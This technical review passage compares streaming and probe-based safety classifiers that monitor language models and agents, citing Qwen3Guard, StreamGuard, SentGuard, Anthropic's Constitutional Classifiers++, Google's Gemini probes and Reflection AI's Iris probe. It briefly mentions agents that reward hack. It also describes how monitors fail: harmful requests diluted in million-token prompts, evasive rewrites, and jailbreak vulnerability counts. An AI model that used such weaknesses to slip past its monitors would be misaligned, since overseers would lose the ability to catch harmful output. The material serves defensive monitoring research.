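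The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* flags a response only after it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial, so a single odd score doesn't stop the response. Its F1 is about two points below that of the version that judges full responses. In a timing test on 813 harmful responses, people marked the sentence in which each became unsafe, and 86% of the classifier's first flags fell in that sentence. The Qwen team had them mark sentences because people often disagree about the exact token. In a set of 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, the classifier detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67%. Reasoning is less orderly than a final answer, and an agent may produce a lot of it between actions.

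A streaming classifier also processes each token only once. A full-response classifier that checks a 640-token response every 32 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, processes 6,720 tokens in total, compared with 640 for the streaming version.

### Forecasting the rest of the response

Kavumba and colleagues' classifier, StreamGuard, predicts how harmful the response is likely to become. To produce a training target for a prefix, four language models each write four continuations, and a Qwen3Guard model scores the completed responses. The target is the average:

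*v*ₜ = (1/16) × Σ harm(*x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ, continuation *m*)

The sum runs over the 16 continuations. If one of the 16 responses that begin "I'll start by listing the branches" is harmful, the target for that opening is about 0.06. The unfinished sentence "To delete your colleague's branches without anyone noticing, first" contains no instructions yet, but its target would probably be close to 1. A classifier trained to find the boundary should let that sentence continue.

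The targets are noisy. If half of all possible continuations are harmful, estimating that share from 16 independent continuations gives a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The targets also take a lot of compute to produce, since labelling every token of a 200-token response requires 3,200 continuations. Labelling roughly every eighth token would require about 400, and Kavumba and colleagues found that this gave the same average F1 as their much denser schedule.

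The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 0.819 on six public collections of responses, compared with 0.804 for the streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size. On the 813 responses from the Qwen team's timing test, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of a set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. The classifiers that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so even the slowest finished before an 8-billion-parameter model could write its next token.

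The forecast depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the harmful responses on time when Llama 3 8B wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B wrote them. A developer whose model tends to refuse halfway through a dangerous answer might need a different forecast from one whose model rarely does.

### Finding risk signals in an existing classifier

Fang and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on whole responses already tracks risk token by token, because it has to build up its final verdict as it reads. Their method, NExT-Guard, looks for this information in the classifier's activations. A network called a sparse autoencoder recodes each token's activations into sparse features, only a few of which are active at once. For every feature *j*, the method takes its highest value in each response and compares harmful responses with harmless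 ones:

*s*ⱼ = (mean in harmful − mean in harmless) / (standard deviation in harmful + standard deviation in harmless)

It typically keeps the 32 features with the highest *s*ⱼ. During streaming, the risk score for a token is the sum of these features' values, each multiplied by its *s*ⱼ. The response ends when the score crosses a threshold. Choosing the features requires labels only for whole responses, not for individual tokens.

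Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, but only its last step requires no training. The activations come from the full-response version of Qwen3Guard, which its developers trained on 1.19 million examples, and the autoencoder also needs training. However, the method achieved an F1 of 0.80 to 0.85 with an ordinary Qwen3 model that had not been trained as a safety classifier, and much of the useful information therefore seems to be in the model's activations even without that training.

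NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 0.843 across three public collections of responses, compared with 0.770 for the next best streaming classifier. The whole advantage comes from one collection, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 0.888 and no competing classifier scored above 0.637, even when given the complete response. On the other two, NExT-Guard averaged about 0.82 and the best competitor 0.84. Fang and colleagues chose the features using training examples from existing safety datasets, which may have helped the method match SafeRLHF's definition of harm. The results are good evidence that token labels aren't essential, but weak evidence that omitting them improves accuracy.

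### Checking at the ends of sentences

SentGuard waits for a punctuation mark before it checks the text. A buffer holds each new piece until it passes the check, while the model writes the next one. The user therefore sees only text that the classifier has approved.

The training data began as about 9,000 complete conversations, with the first harmful sentence marked in each harmful one. The researchers cut the responses off at different points to produce about 62,000 examples. For each harmful response, they labelled as safe up to two prefixes that ended before the first harmful sentence. They labelled the complete response as unsafe, along with up to three prefixes that ended shortly after that sentence. On one public test set, WildGuardTest, adding these partial responses to the training data raised the share of harmful responses caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

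Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.4% of harmless ones. The streaming Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters averaged about 70% and 9% on the same tests. The splitter also cuts at commas, so a "sentence" here averages about ten tokens, and two of them may not make one full sentence.

If a response has *M* pieces of *n* tokens each, a check takes *D* seconds and the model writes *v* tokens per second, the added delay is:

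delay = (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *n*/*v*) + *D*

The first part is zero as long as each check finishes before the model has written the next piece. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check, and a model that writes 160 tokens per second takes 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens. The user then waits only 36 milliseconds, for the last check. Pausing the model during each of 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds.

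A classifier can also check at fixed intervals. *PGuard* (2026), a classifier for models that handle text and images, can report a score once every *p* tokens. If harm is equally likely to begin at any token, this adds an average of (*p* − 1)/2 tokens to the delay, or 4.5 tokens when *p* is 10.

BeaverTails, a public collection of model responses, is one of the few test sets for which F1 scores are available for all five classifiers:

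| Classifier | Labels used for training | F1 on BeaverTails | Timing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Harmful words, marked by a rule | 0.834 | Stops after 18% of tokens on average |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | First harmful token, from continuations and a judge | 0.842–0.859 | 86% of first flags in the marked sentence |
| StreamGuard | Average harm of 16 continuations | 0.866 | 92.6% on time, 4.9% missed |
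| NExT-Guard | Whole responses only | 0.812 | Close to where people marked the harm |
| SentGuard | First harmful sentence | 0.812, on complete responses | 90.5% caught within two sentences |

The F1 scores are close together, considering how different the labels are. Their exact ranking means little, because they come from several papers with different test conditions. On Safe-RLHF, for example, the full-response Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters scored between 0.64 and 0.71 in the Qwen team's test but 0.932 in SentGuard's. The timing results aren't comparable at all, because each uses a different measure.

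### Whether an early stop is a mistake

Fang and colleagues tested when classifiers stop a harmful response, using 300 responses in which the harmful passage was easy to locate. People marked the harmful tokens, and the researchers recorded where each classifier first stopped the response, as a fraction of its length. NExT-Guard's stops were distributed much like the points where the harm began. The Streaming Content Monitor and the streaming Qwen3Guard, both trained on token labels, tended to stop earlier. Fang and colleagues conclude that these two react to keywords.

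This seems to conflict with the Qwen team's finding that 86% of first flags fell in the right sentence. But in 91% of those 813 responses, the harm began in the first sentence, so the classifier had little room to stop too early. The 300 responses are a better test for premature stops, but that test compares only the overall distributions. A classifier that stopped too early on half of the responses and too late on the other half could still match the distribution of harm well.

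A more basic objection is that all 300 responses did become harmful, so an early stop never cut off a harmless answer. From Kavumba and colleagues' point of view, a classifier that stopped before the first harmful word may have correctly predicted the harm and spared the user the harmful text. To test whether a classifier predicts harm or reacts to keywords, one could collect the prefixes at which it stops early, have the model continue each one many times, and count how many continuations turn out harmful.

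The two views accept different errors. Stopping on a forecast cuts off some answers that would have been harmless, such as one that names a dangerous method in order to warn against it. Waiting for explicit harm lets the first harmful tokens through, even when the prefix has made them almost certain. If a harmful response costs *H* and a wrongly stopped one costs *W*, and the only choice is between stopping now and letting the response finish, stopping is better when:

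*v* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

where *v* is the forecast probability of harm. If harm costs nine times as much as a wrong stop, the threshold is 0.1, and nine out of ten responses stopped at exactly that forecast would have been harmless. Kavumba and colleagues' own experiments show the trade-off. When they trained StreamGuard on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average, on-time stops rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false positives on the harmless look-alikes rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

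A second check can prevent many false alarms from stopping a response. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small streaming classifier raises the first alarm. A second copy of the classifier, with extra training, then predicts how the response will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". With GPT-4o writing the responses, the second check cut the share of harmless requests wrongly refused from 28.4% to 7.2%. The benchmarks used requests designed to sound dangerous, so both rates would be lower in ordinary use.

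The second check accounts for nearly all of this improvement, since the share was 28.7% without it. Adding it raised the attack success rate only slightly, from 12.0% with the first classifier alone to 12.5% with the full system. But the model keeps writing while the second check runs, and that check can generate up to 1,024 tokens. Unless the system holds the text back, the user may read much of a harmful answer before the check finishes.

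### Why tool calls are different

A tool call does nothing until the system runs it, so a check just before that point can read the complete call and still prevent the harm. A harmful sentence in a chat can do damage as soon as the user reads it. The threshold formula no longer applies for tool calls, because the system has a third option of waiting for the rest of the call.

The end of a command can change what it does. An agent might write a command that deletes branches on the shared server and finish it with "--dry-run", which makes the program show what it would do without doing it. A classifier that stopped reading at "delete" would have blocked a sensible precaution. The agent's reasoning can also change direction, as in "I could delete the branches on the server, but the user probably meant the local copies".

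Checking a tool call before it is complete is more useful for saving time than for saving tokens. A classifier can read the agent's reasoning and the first part of the call while the model is still writing, as SentGuard does with chat responses, so that only the last piece remains to be checked before the call runs. The token savings are small. If calls are 60 tokens long and one in 10,000 is harmful, stopping every harmful call at its first token would save an average of about 0.006 tokens per call.

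Stopping output early still makes sense when an agent sends text straight to a user, or when the system starts running one tool call while the model is writing the next. Some harm also builds up over several calls, and benchmarks for agents test whether a classifier can intervene before the first hazardous call.

After a classifier flags unfinished output, the system can also rewind and let the model try again. The Qwen team combined its streaming classifier with a method that holds back 40 tokens, deletes the unsafe part and allows up to five retries. In a test on mostly harmful requests, this raised a small model's share of safe responses from 47.5% to 85.7%, with an average wait of 70 extra tokens. An agent could rewind a proposed tool call in the same way, but only before the call runs.

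Fang and colleagues mention blocking tool calls as future work, but some of the methods would need changes before they could be used for this. SentGuard's splitter has no special handling for code or web addresses, so it would cut a file name such as "notes.txt" in two. When preparing training examples from partial responses, it also drops any text after the last punctuation mark, and commands often don't end with punctuation. StreamGuard's forecasts would be harder to produce, because continuing a session beyond a tool call requires the result of that call. A developer would have to run thousands of unfinished sessions in an isolated test environment or have a language model invent the results.

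## Experiments with probes as the first of two stages

A probe uses so little compute that it can check every token, leaving only the suspicious cases for a slower text classifier. In experiments at Anthropic and Google, such pairs did about as well as the text classifier alone, and sometimes better, using a small fraction of the compute. Nearly all of this work is about people seeking dangerous help from a chatbot, and the results may not fully apply to the actions of agents.

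### How much of the model to reuse

Screening prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, tested two ways to avoid most of that cost. One was a linear probe. The other was a copy of the model's last layer, retrained to answer "harmful" or "not" from the activations of the layers below. The original layer still produces the reply, so the retraining can't change how the model behaves.

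They trained every classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from people hired to defeat an earlier classifier. It also had harmless prompts, many of which looked harmful. For comparison, they trained text classifiers of five sizes, the largest as big as the monitored model. They scored the classifiers with a version of AUC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives equal weight to each tenfold range.

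| Classifier | Approximate cost, as a share of the monitored model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below the smallest text classifier, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the text classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe with a question after the prompt | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with the text classifier that costs 25% |

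The costs of the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

The first two probes have the same weights and differ only in how they combine tokens at test time. The moving-average probe converts each token's activations into a score *s*ₜ between 0 and 1, then computes:

*m*ₜ = 0.5 × *s*ₜ + 0.5 × *m*ₜ₋₁

Its final score is the highest *m*ₜ in the prompt. Suppose 50 consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token prompt are harmful. Before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale, the harmful tokens score 3 and the others −4. Averaging over all tokens gives −3.965, which converts to 0.019, barely above the 0.018 of an entirely harmless prompt. The moving average reaches 0.92 after five harmful tokens.

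The probe with a question works like the one Tillman and Mossing tested. When there isn't enough compute for the question's extra tokens, they recommend probes on sparse features, which outperformed probes on raw activations in their tests.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The single retrained layer had significantly higher validation loss, measured on prompts like those in the training set, than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. It probably matched them on the test because activations from a larger model generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. A developer who chose between these designs by validation loss could easily choose the wrong one.

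Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then used each design as the first stage of a cascade, with the largest text classifier as the second. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer worked best, and either could cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. The probe has a clear advantage when compute is tightly limited. If the whole cascade may use only 5% of the largest classifier's compute, the retrained layer takes up 4.25 percentage points and leaves enough to escalate 0.75% of harmless prompts, while the probe leaves enough to escalate 4.9%.

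Some cascades slightly outperformed the largest classifier alone. When the two stages make different mistakes, a lenient first stage can remove many of the second stage's false alarms but few of its correct flags. An attacker could undo this benefit by finding prompts that the first stage reliably scores as harmless. The test doesn't measure that risk, because the hired attackers had targeted other models and knew nothing about these probes.

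### A loss that tolerates a harmless opening

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026) extended the approach to replies that the model is still writing. Each training label covered a whole exchange, both the user's request and the model's reply. As with the streaming classifiers, many harmless tokens at the start of a harmful exchange may therefore be labelled "harmful".

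The probe joins the activations from every layer of the monitored model into one long vector, *ψ*ₜ, for each token. It computes a raw score *z*ₜ = *W*·*ψ*ₜ + *b*, which is positive when harm is more likely than not, and averages it over the last 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging keeps a single high-scoring token from stopping a reply. If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 10, the average is about −2.2, still well on the harmless side. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

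The loss for an exchange with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) is a weighted sum over positions:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The second sum runs over all positions *s*, so the weights add up to 1. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the paper sets it to 1.

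In this invented example, two exchanges have four positions each, and the first three are the same harmless opening in both. The fourth position is harmful in one exchange, where the probe scores it 3, and harmless in the other, where the probe scores it −3. The table compares two possible probe scores for the opening, 0 (a 50% chance of harm) and −3 (about 5%).

| Loss | Opening scored 0 | Opening scored −3 |
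|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, harmful exchange | 0.53 | 2.30 |
| Equal weights, harmless exchange | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| **Equal weights, total** | **1.06** | **2.35** |
| Softmax weights, harmful exchange | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Softmax weights, harmless exchange | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| **Softmax weights, total** | **0.81** | **0.12** |

With equal weights, training pushes the predicted probability of harm for the opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The correct score of −3 gives a much lower loss when the weights come from a softmax. The fourth position in the harmful exchange then has a weight of exp(3)/(exp(3) + 3 × exp(−3)), or 99.3%, so the opening has little effect.

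The same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. If the probe wrongly scored the last position of the harmless exchange at 3, the loss would be 3.03 with softmax weights and 0.80 with equal weights. This suits a streaming classifier, because one false alarm anywhere blocks the rest of the reply.

### Which parts of the design mattered

Cunningham and colleagues tested variants of a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of those testers had contributed training data. The researchers set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat and measured how often harmful replies went unflagged.

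Averaging and softmax weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. A window of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The combined loss also beat two versions of an alternative that trains on the highest score so far in the exchange. In the simpler version, only the highest-scoring position affects the weights at each training step, which can make training harder.

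The probe that used every layer let through about 1.4% of harmful attempts, and probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse. This is consistent with the finding that retraining extra layers didn't help, because a linear probe can't do further computation on its inputs and may need information from several depths.

The probe was trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more didn't improve it. Replacing the original labels with scores from a large text classifier also made little difference. The size of the full dataset isn't public, so the number of examples in that quarter is unknown. Still, a developer who can generate synthetic data could check early whether the probe has stopped improving and, if it has, spend the remaining effort on rarer kinds of cases.

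The probe beat a text classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and nearly matched one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A threshold that suits WildChat's ordinary conversations can still produce many false alarms on biologists' requests.

The probe's own computation is negligible. Cunningham and colleagues take the open model Gemma 3 27B to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. With one multiplication and one addition per activation, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Even if the model had twice as many layers, each twice as wide, the text classifier would need over 5,000 times as many operations as the probe.

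Anthropic's team found it better to recompute activations during training than to save them, because moving saved activations between different kinds of memory took so long. They could then train several versions of the probe at once on the same activations.

### Adding the two scores

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe checks every exchange as the model writes, and when the score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two raw scores:

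*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(text classifier)

Suppose the probe gives an escalated exchange a score of 3, the text classifier gives it −2, and the system blocks anything above 0. The combined score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, so the system blocks the exchange. The text classifier alone would let it through. If the probe score were 1, the combined score would be −0.35 and the system would let the exchange continue.

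Adding scores helps most when the classifiers make different errors. If two scores have errors with variance σ² and correlation *ρ*, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + *ρ*)/2. This is 95% of the original variance when *ρ* is 0.9, and 75% when *ρ* is 0.5. On the testers' exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also worked much better than combining two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is, but equal weights were nearly as good for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

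Combining scores can't recover a case that the probe never escalates, so the first stage still limits recall.

### Cost, refusals and attempts to defeat the system

The table compares four systems. The first uses separate classifiers for the request and the reply, the second uses one text classifier that reads both together, and the third uses a cascade of two text classifiers. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

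| System | Compute, relative to the first | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The probe escalated only about 5.5% of traffic, and the cascade used less than a fortieth of the single classifier's compute. Part of that reduction came from an updated text classifier and more efficient software, which had already cut compute by a factor of three before the team added a cascade.

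The refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the classifier's verdicts did not affect users. The classifier would have refused about one query in 2,000 (0.05%), or roughly one in 110 of those that the probe escalated. This is a large improvement on Anthropic's first published system, which refused 0.38%. But two other systems in the table refused less, and the new system's main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

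The evidence on security is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the rate found for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries were independent, testers would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The rules and questions also changed somewhat in the later rounds. The 1,700 hours of testing are good evidence that the system that uses less compute is hard to defeat, but they don't establish that it is harder to defeat than the others.

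No tester found a method of getting all eight questions answered in comparable detail. Paid testers of the cascade without a probe hadn't found one either, but experts outside that programme later did, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around a classifier could let harmful requests through, however good the classifier was.

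### Prompts of up to a million tokens

Anthropic cut the exchanges in its probe comparisons to at most 20,000 tokens. A coding agent may read far more than that, and Google found that length alone could make a good probe useless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on short prompts and on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Each long harmful prompt had a short harmful request surrounded by harmless code.

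The simplest probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 14% of short harmful prompts and 99% of long ones. An attention probe missed 10% and 88%. Its score is a weighted average:

score = Σ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j* and *a*ⱼ is its weight. Suppose the probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful tokens have 75% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they have 0.3%, so the score depends almost entirely on the harmless tokens.

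Taking the highest score instead of an average removes this dilution. Google's MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. It missed only one long harmful prompt, but it flagged 7.8% of the long harmless ones, since each of their roughly 900,000 tokens was another chance for a high score. The moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study also takes a maximum and had the same problem.

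Google selected a compromise design for further tests. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score, so several neighbouring tokens have to look harmful before the score rises. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found another design that worked about as well.

| Classifier | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmful prompts missed | Weighted error, all tests |
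|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
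| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 2.21% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but raised the cost of training 22-fold. If each token had 4,096 activations of two bytes each, a million-token prompt would take up about 8 gigabytes, so a whole training set wouldn't fit in the processors' memory. A developer with few long examples has another reason to prefer a design that generalises from short ones.

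The percentages suggest that the test had 231 long harmful prompts. The selected probe missed 7 of them (Wilson interval for the miss rate: 1.5% to 6.1%) and AlphaEvolve's probe missed 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary attention probe missed 203.

According to the paper's text, one of its probes, a variant of the selected design, outperforms all the language models. But in the paper's own results, that probe's weighted error is 2.50%, higher than that of either Flash or Pro. The weighting is also unclear. By the stated formula, false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as misses, but recalculating the errors from the published rates gives a factor of 25. With a factor of ten, Flash would still come first in the table, at 3.1%, and the selected probe's error would be 4.2%.

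No design did well on everything. The selected probe missed 26% of conversations that turned harmful only after several messages, even though its training data included such conversations. Flash missed 14%. The probe also missed 42% of prompts that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection, while Flash missed 21%. Google concludes that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the classifier.

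A probe's design affected its test error much more than its random starting point did. Google trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This cut the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical starting point, while changing from the simplest linear probe to the best design cut it by 3.9 points. Trying many starting points is still worthwhile because training a probe takes little compute, but the run with the lowest validation error often wasn't the one that did best on the test.

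### Sending only the uncertain prompts to a language model

Google's cascade has two thresholds. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one and flags it if the score is above the upper one. A prompted language model classifies prompts that score in between, without using the probe's score. This differs from Anthropic's system, where a high probe score always leads to a second check and still counts in the final decision.

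Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually raised the error, presumably because its answers replaced correct ones from the probe. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though Google's estimate left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

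The confidence intervals overlap for most of these comparisons, and the best settings come from trying many thresholds and comparing errors on the test data. There is therefore strong evidence that a cascade can save most of the cost of running a language model, but weaker evidence that it is also more accurate. Google has used what it learned in probes that now run on public versions of Gemini.

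The first stage can screen for a topic instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first stage detects only whether a conversation is about biology. A topic is easier to recognise than harmful intent, but the second stage must then check every harmless biology question too. OpenAI has since added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to the safeguards of GPT-5.6.

### From conversations to agents

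AI companies are also starting to use probes to detect agents that misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI monitors its own agents with a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer and then an investigative agent. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in a model's activations when it reward hacks, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's probes can detect this in real time.

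The Anthropic and Google experiments tested only requests for dangerous information, where the subject of the request was often a strong clue. Whether an agent may delete branches on a shared server depends instead on what the user authorised. A token's activations can reflect earlier parts of the session, so a probe could in principle take the authorisation into account, but Raghav's probe couldn't tell permitted disclosures from forbidden ones.

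Such a probe could still be a useful first stage. If 3% of an agent's actions delete something and the probe escalates all of them, a text classifier can check each one against the user's instructions and skip the other 97%. In that case the text classifier should probably make the final decision alone, as in Google's cascade. A probe score that reflects only whether the agent is deleting something doesn't show whether the user allowed it, so giving that score 55% of the weight could block deletions the user had asked for.

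The agent would also have to wait for the second check before running an escalated command, whereas a chat model can keep writing during the check. In long sessions, harm can build up over many steps, and a ten-token window may miss it. Alfano and colleagues address this with a probe that carries information forward through the session and is trained on labelled chunks.

A company that builds its agent on another developer's model usually can't read that model's activations. It could run an open model over the session and probe that instead, but it would then pay to run a second model on every token and lose most of the saving from using a probe.

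Even a developer with full access has to fit a new probe for each model, because the same direction in the activations may not represent the same thing in the next version. The developer can reuse the labelled examples, but has to run them all through the new model and recalibrate the threshold on harmless sessions. A text classifier can keep its weights when the agent's model changes, but it needs retesting if the new model writes or acts differently.

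## A large experiment on long agent sessions and the cost of running a probe

Anthropic's and Google's probes screened requests to a chatbot. Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI trained a probe on agent sessions, some more than 200,000 tokens long. Their Iris Cyber Probe checks both users' requests and the agent's actions for cybersecurity misuse. It runs on the activations of Beam, the company's language model, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The probe found many more harmful passages than prompted language models did. But training it took about a million labelled chunks, and it slowed the agent's responses far more than its tiny amount of arithmetic would suggest.

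### How the sessions got their labels

The training set had 52,387 trajectories, half of them longer than 18,600 tokens. About 28,000 came from deployment, 17,000 from a synthetic campaign in which a language model played a user with an assigned goal, and 7,000 from two data vendors. Harm occurs in 46% of the trajectories, and even in 45% of the deployment trajectories in the test set, so the data is not a sample of ordinary use.

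A harmful goal doesn't always produce a harmful trajectory, because the agent may refuse or do something else. The labels therefore had to come from what happened in each session. Alfano and colleagues produced them in these steps:

1. The structure of the text and code supplies candidate boundaries, such as the ends of paragraphs and sentences.
2. A language model reads the whole trajectory and picks among these boundaries. It keeps text that serves one operation together, and starts a new chunk where the intent or behaviour changes.
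3. A language model acting as judge works through a fixed graph of policy questions for each chunk. It sees the trajectory only up to that chunk.
4. If the judge is uncertain about an answer, it gets more specific questions or follows both branches.
5. The chunk gets a label only if every branch that is still open leads to the same verdict.

Suppose an agent scans a network and the judge can't tell whether the user is allowed to test it. If the scan would be harmless with permission but harmful without it, the chunk stays unlabelled. If the agent steals credentials instead, the chunk is labelled "harmful" because the theft would be harmful with or without permission. An unlabelled chunk stays in the input as context, but the probe's scores on it don't affect training.

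Only 99 of the 117,290 user requests and agent passages in the test data (0.08%) lacked a label, so the rule that left them out can't have made the test much easier. The small number of missing labels may also mean that the judge was overconfident, which would fit with the harmful content that the researchers found in chunks labelled harmless.

The resulting training set has 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful. That is about 20 chunks per trajectory and 2,000 tokens per chunk.

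### A probe with a memory

A linear probe scores each token from that token's activations alone. The Iris Cyber Probe also keeps a running memory of the session, which it updates at every token:

1. It takes the 5,120 activations that enter one of Beam's layers and compresses them into 64 features.
2. It uses these features to update a memory of 128 numbers.
3. It computes a score between 0 and 1 from the memory.

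The second step uses a design called a minGRU. For each of the 128 numbers, the update is:

*u*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) × *u*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ × *c*ₜ

Here *u*ₜ₋₁ is the old value, *c*ₜ is a candidate for the new one, and *g*ₜ is a gate between 0 and 1. The probe computes *c*ₜ and *g*ₜ from the current token's features. The new value is close to the candidate when the gate is near 1 and close to the old value when the gate is near 0. If the gate stays near 0, something the user wrote early in a session can still affect the score thousands of tokens later.

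Almost all of the probe's 349,697 parameters are in the first step, which has 5,120 × 64 (about 328,000) weights. As in Anthropic's probe for conversations, the loss gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, but it does this within one chunk at a time.

Alfano and colleagues compared six designs, and having memory helped much more than the choice between kinds of memory. They measured performance with a partial AUC that covers false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of *p* corresponds to an average recall of 1.9*p* − 0.9 over that range. The probe scored 0.884 for chunks, which is an average recall of 78%, compared with 5% for chance. Three other designs that can use earlier tokens averaged 75% to 77%, and the differences are small compared with the margin of error. A probe without memory averaged 69%. The weakest design, at 59%, was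 an attention probe that averages over the whole session so far. This averaging can dilute a short harmful passage, as in Google's tests.

One of the close competitors uses full attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. By the paper's formulas, it needs about 15 times as much arithmetic per token as the minGRU in a session of typical length, and about 150 times as much at 200,000 tokens. The minGRU needs the same amount of arithmetic per token however long the session is.

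### What the probe caught

Alfano and colleagues calibrated every classifier to flag at most 5% or 1% of the harmless validation trajectories. They then measured how many chunks each one flagged in 6,282 new trajectories. The language models read one chunk at a time with the preceding context and scored that chunk from 0 to 100.

| Classifier | Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | Harmless chunks flagged, 1% setting |
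|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 65.0% | 1.6% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 50.3% | 1.4% |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 72.7% | 7.2% | 27.7% | 0.9% |
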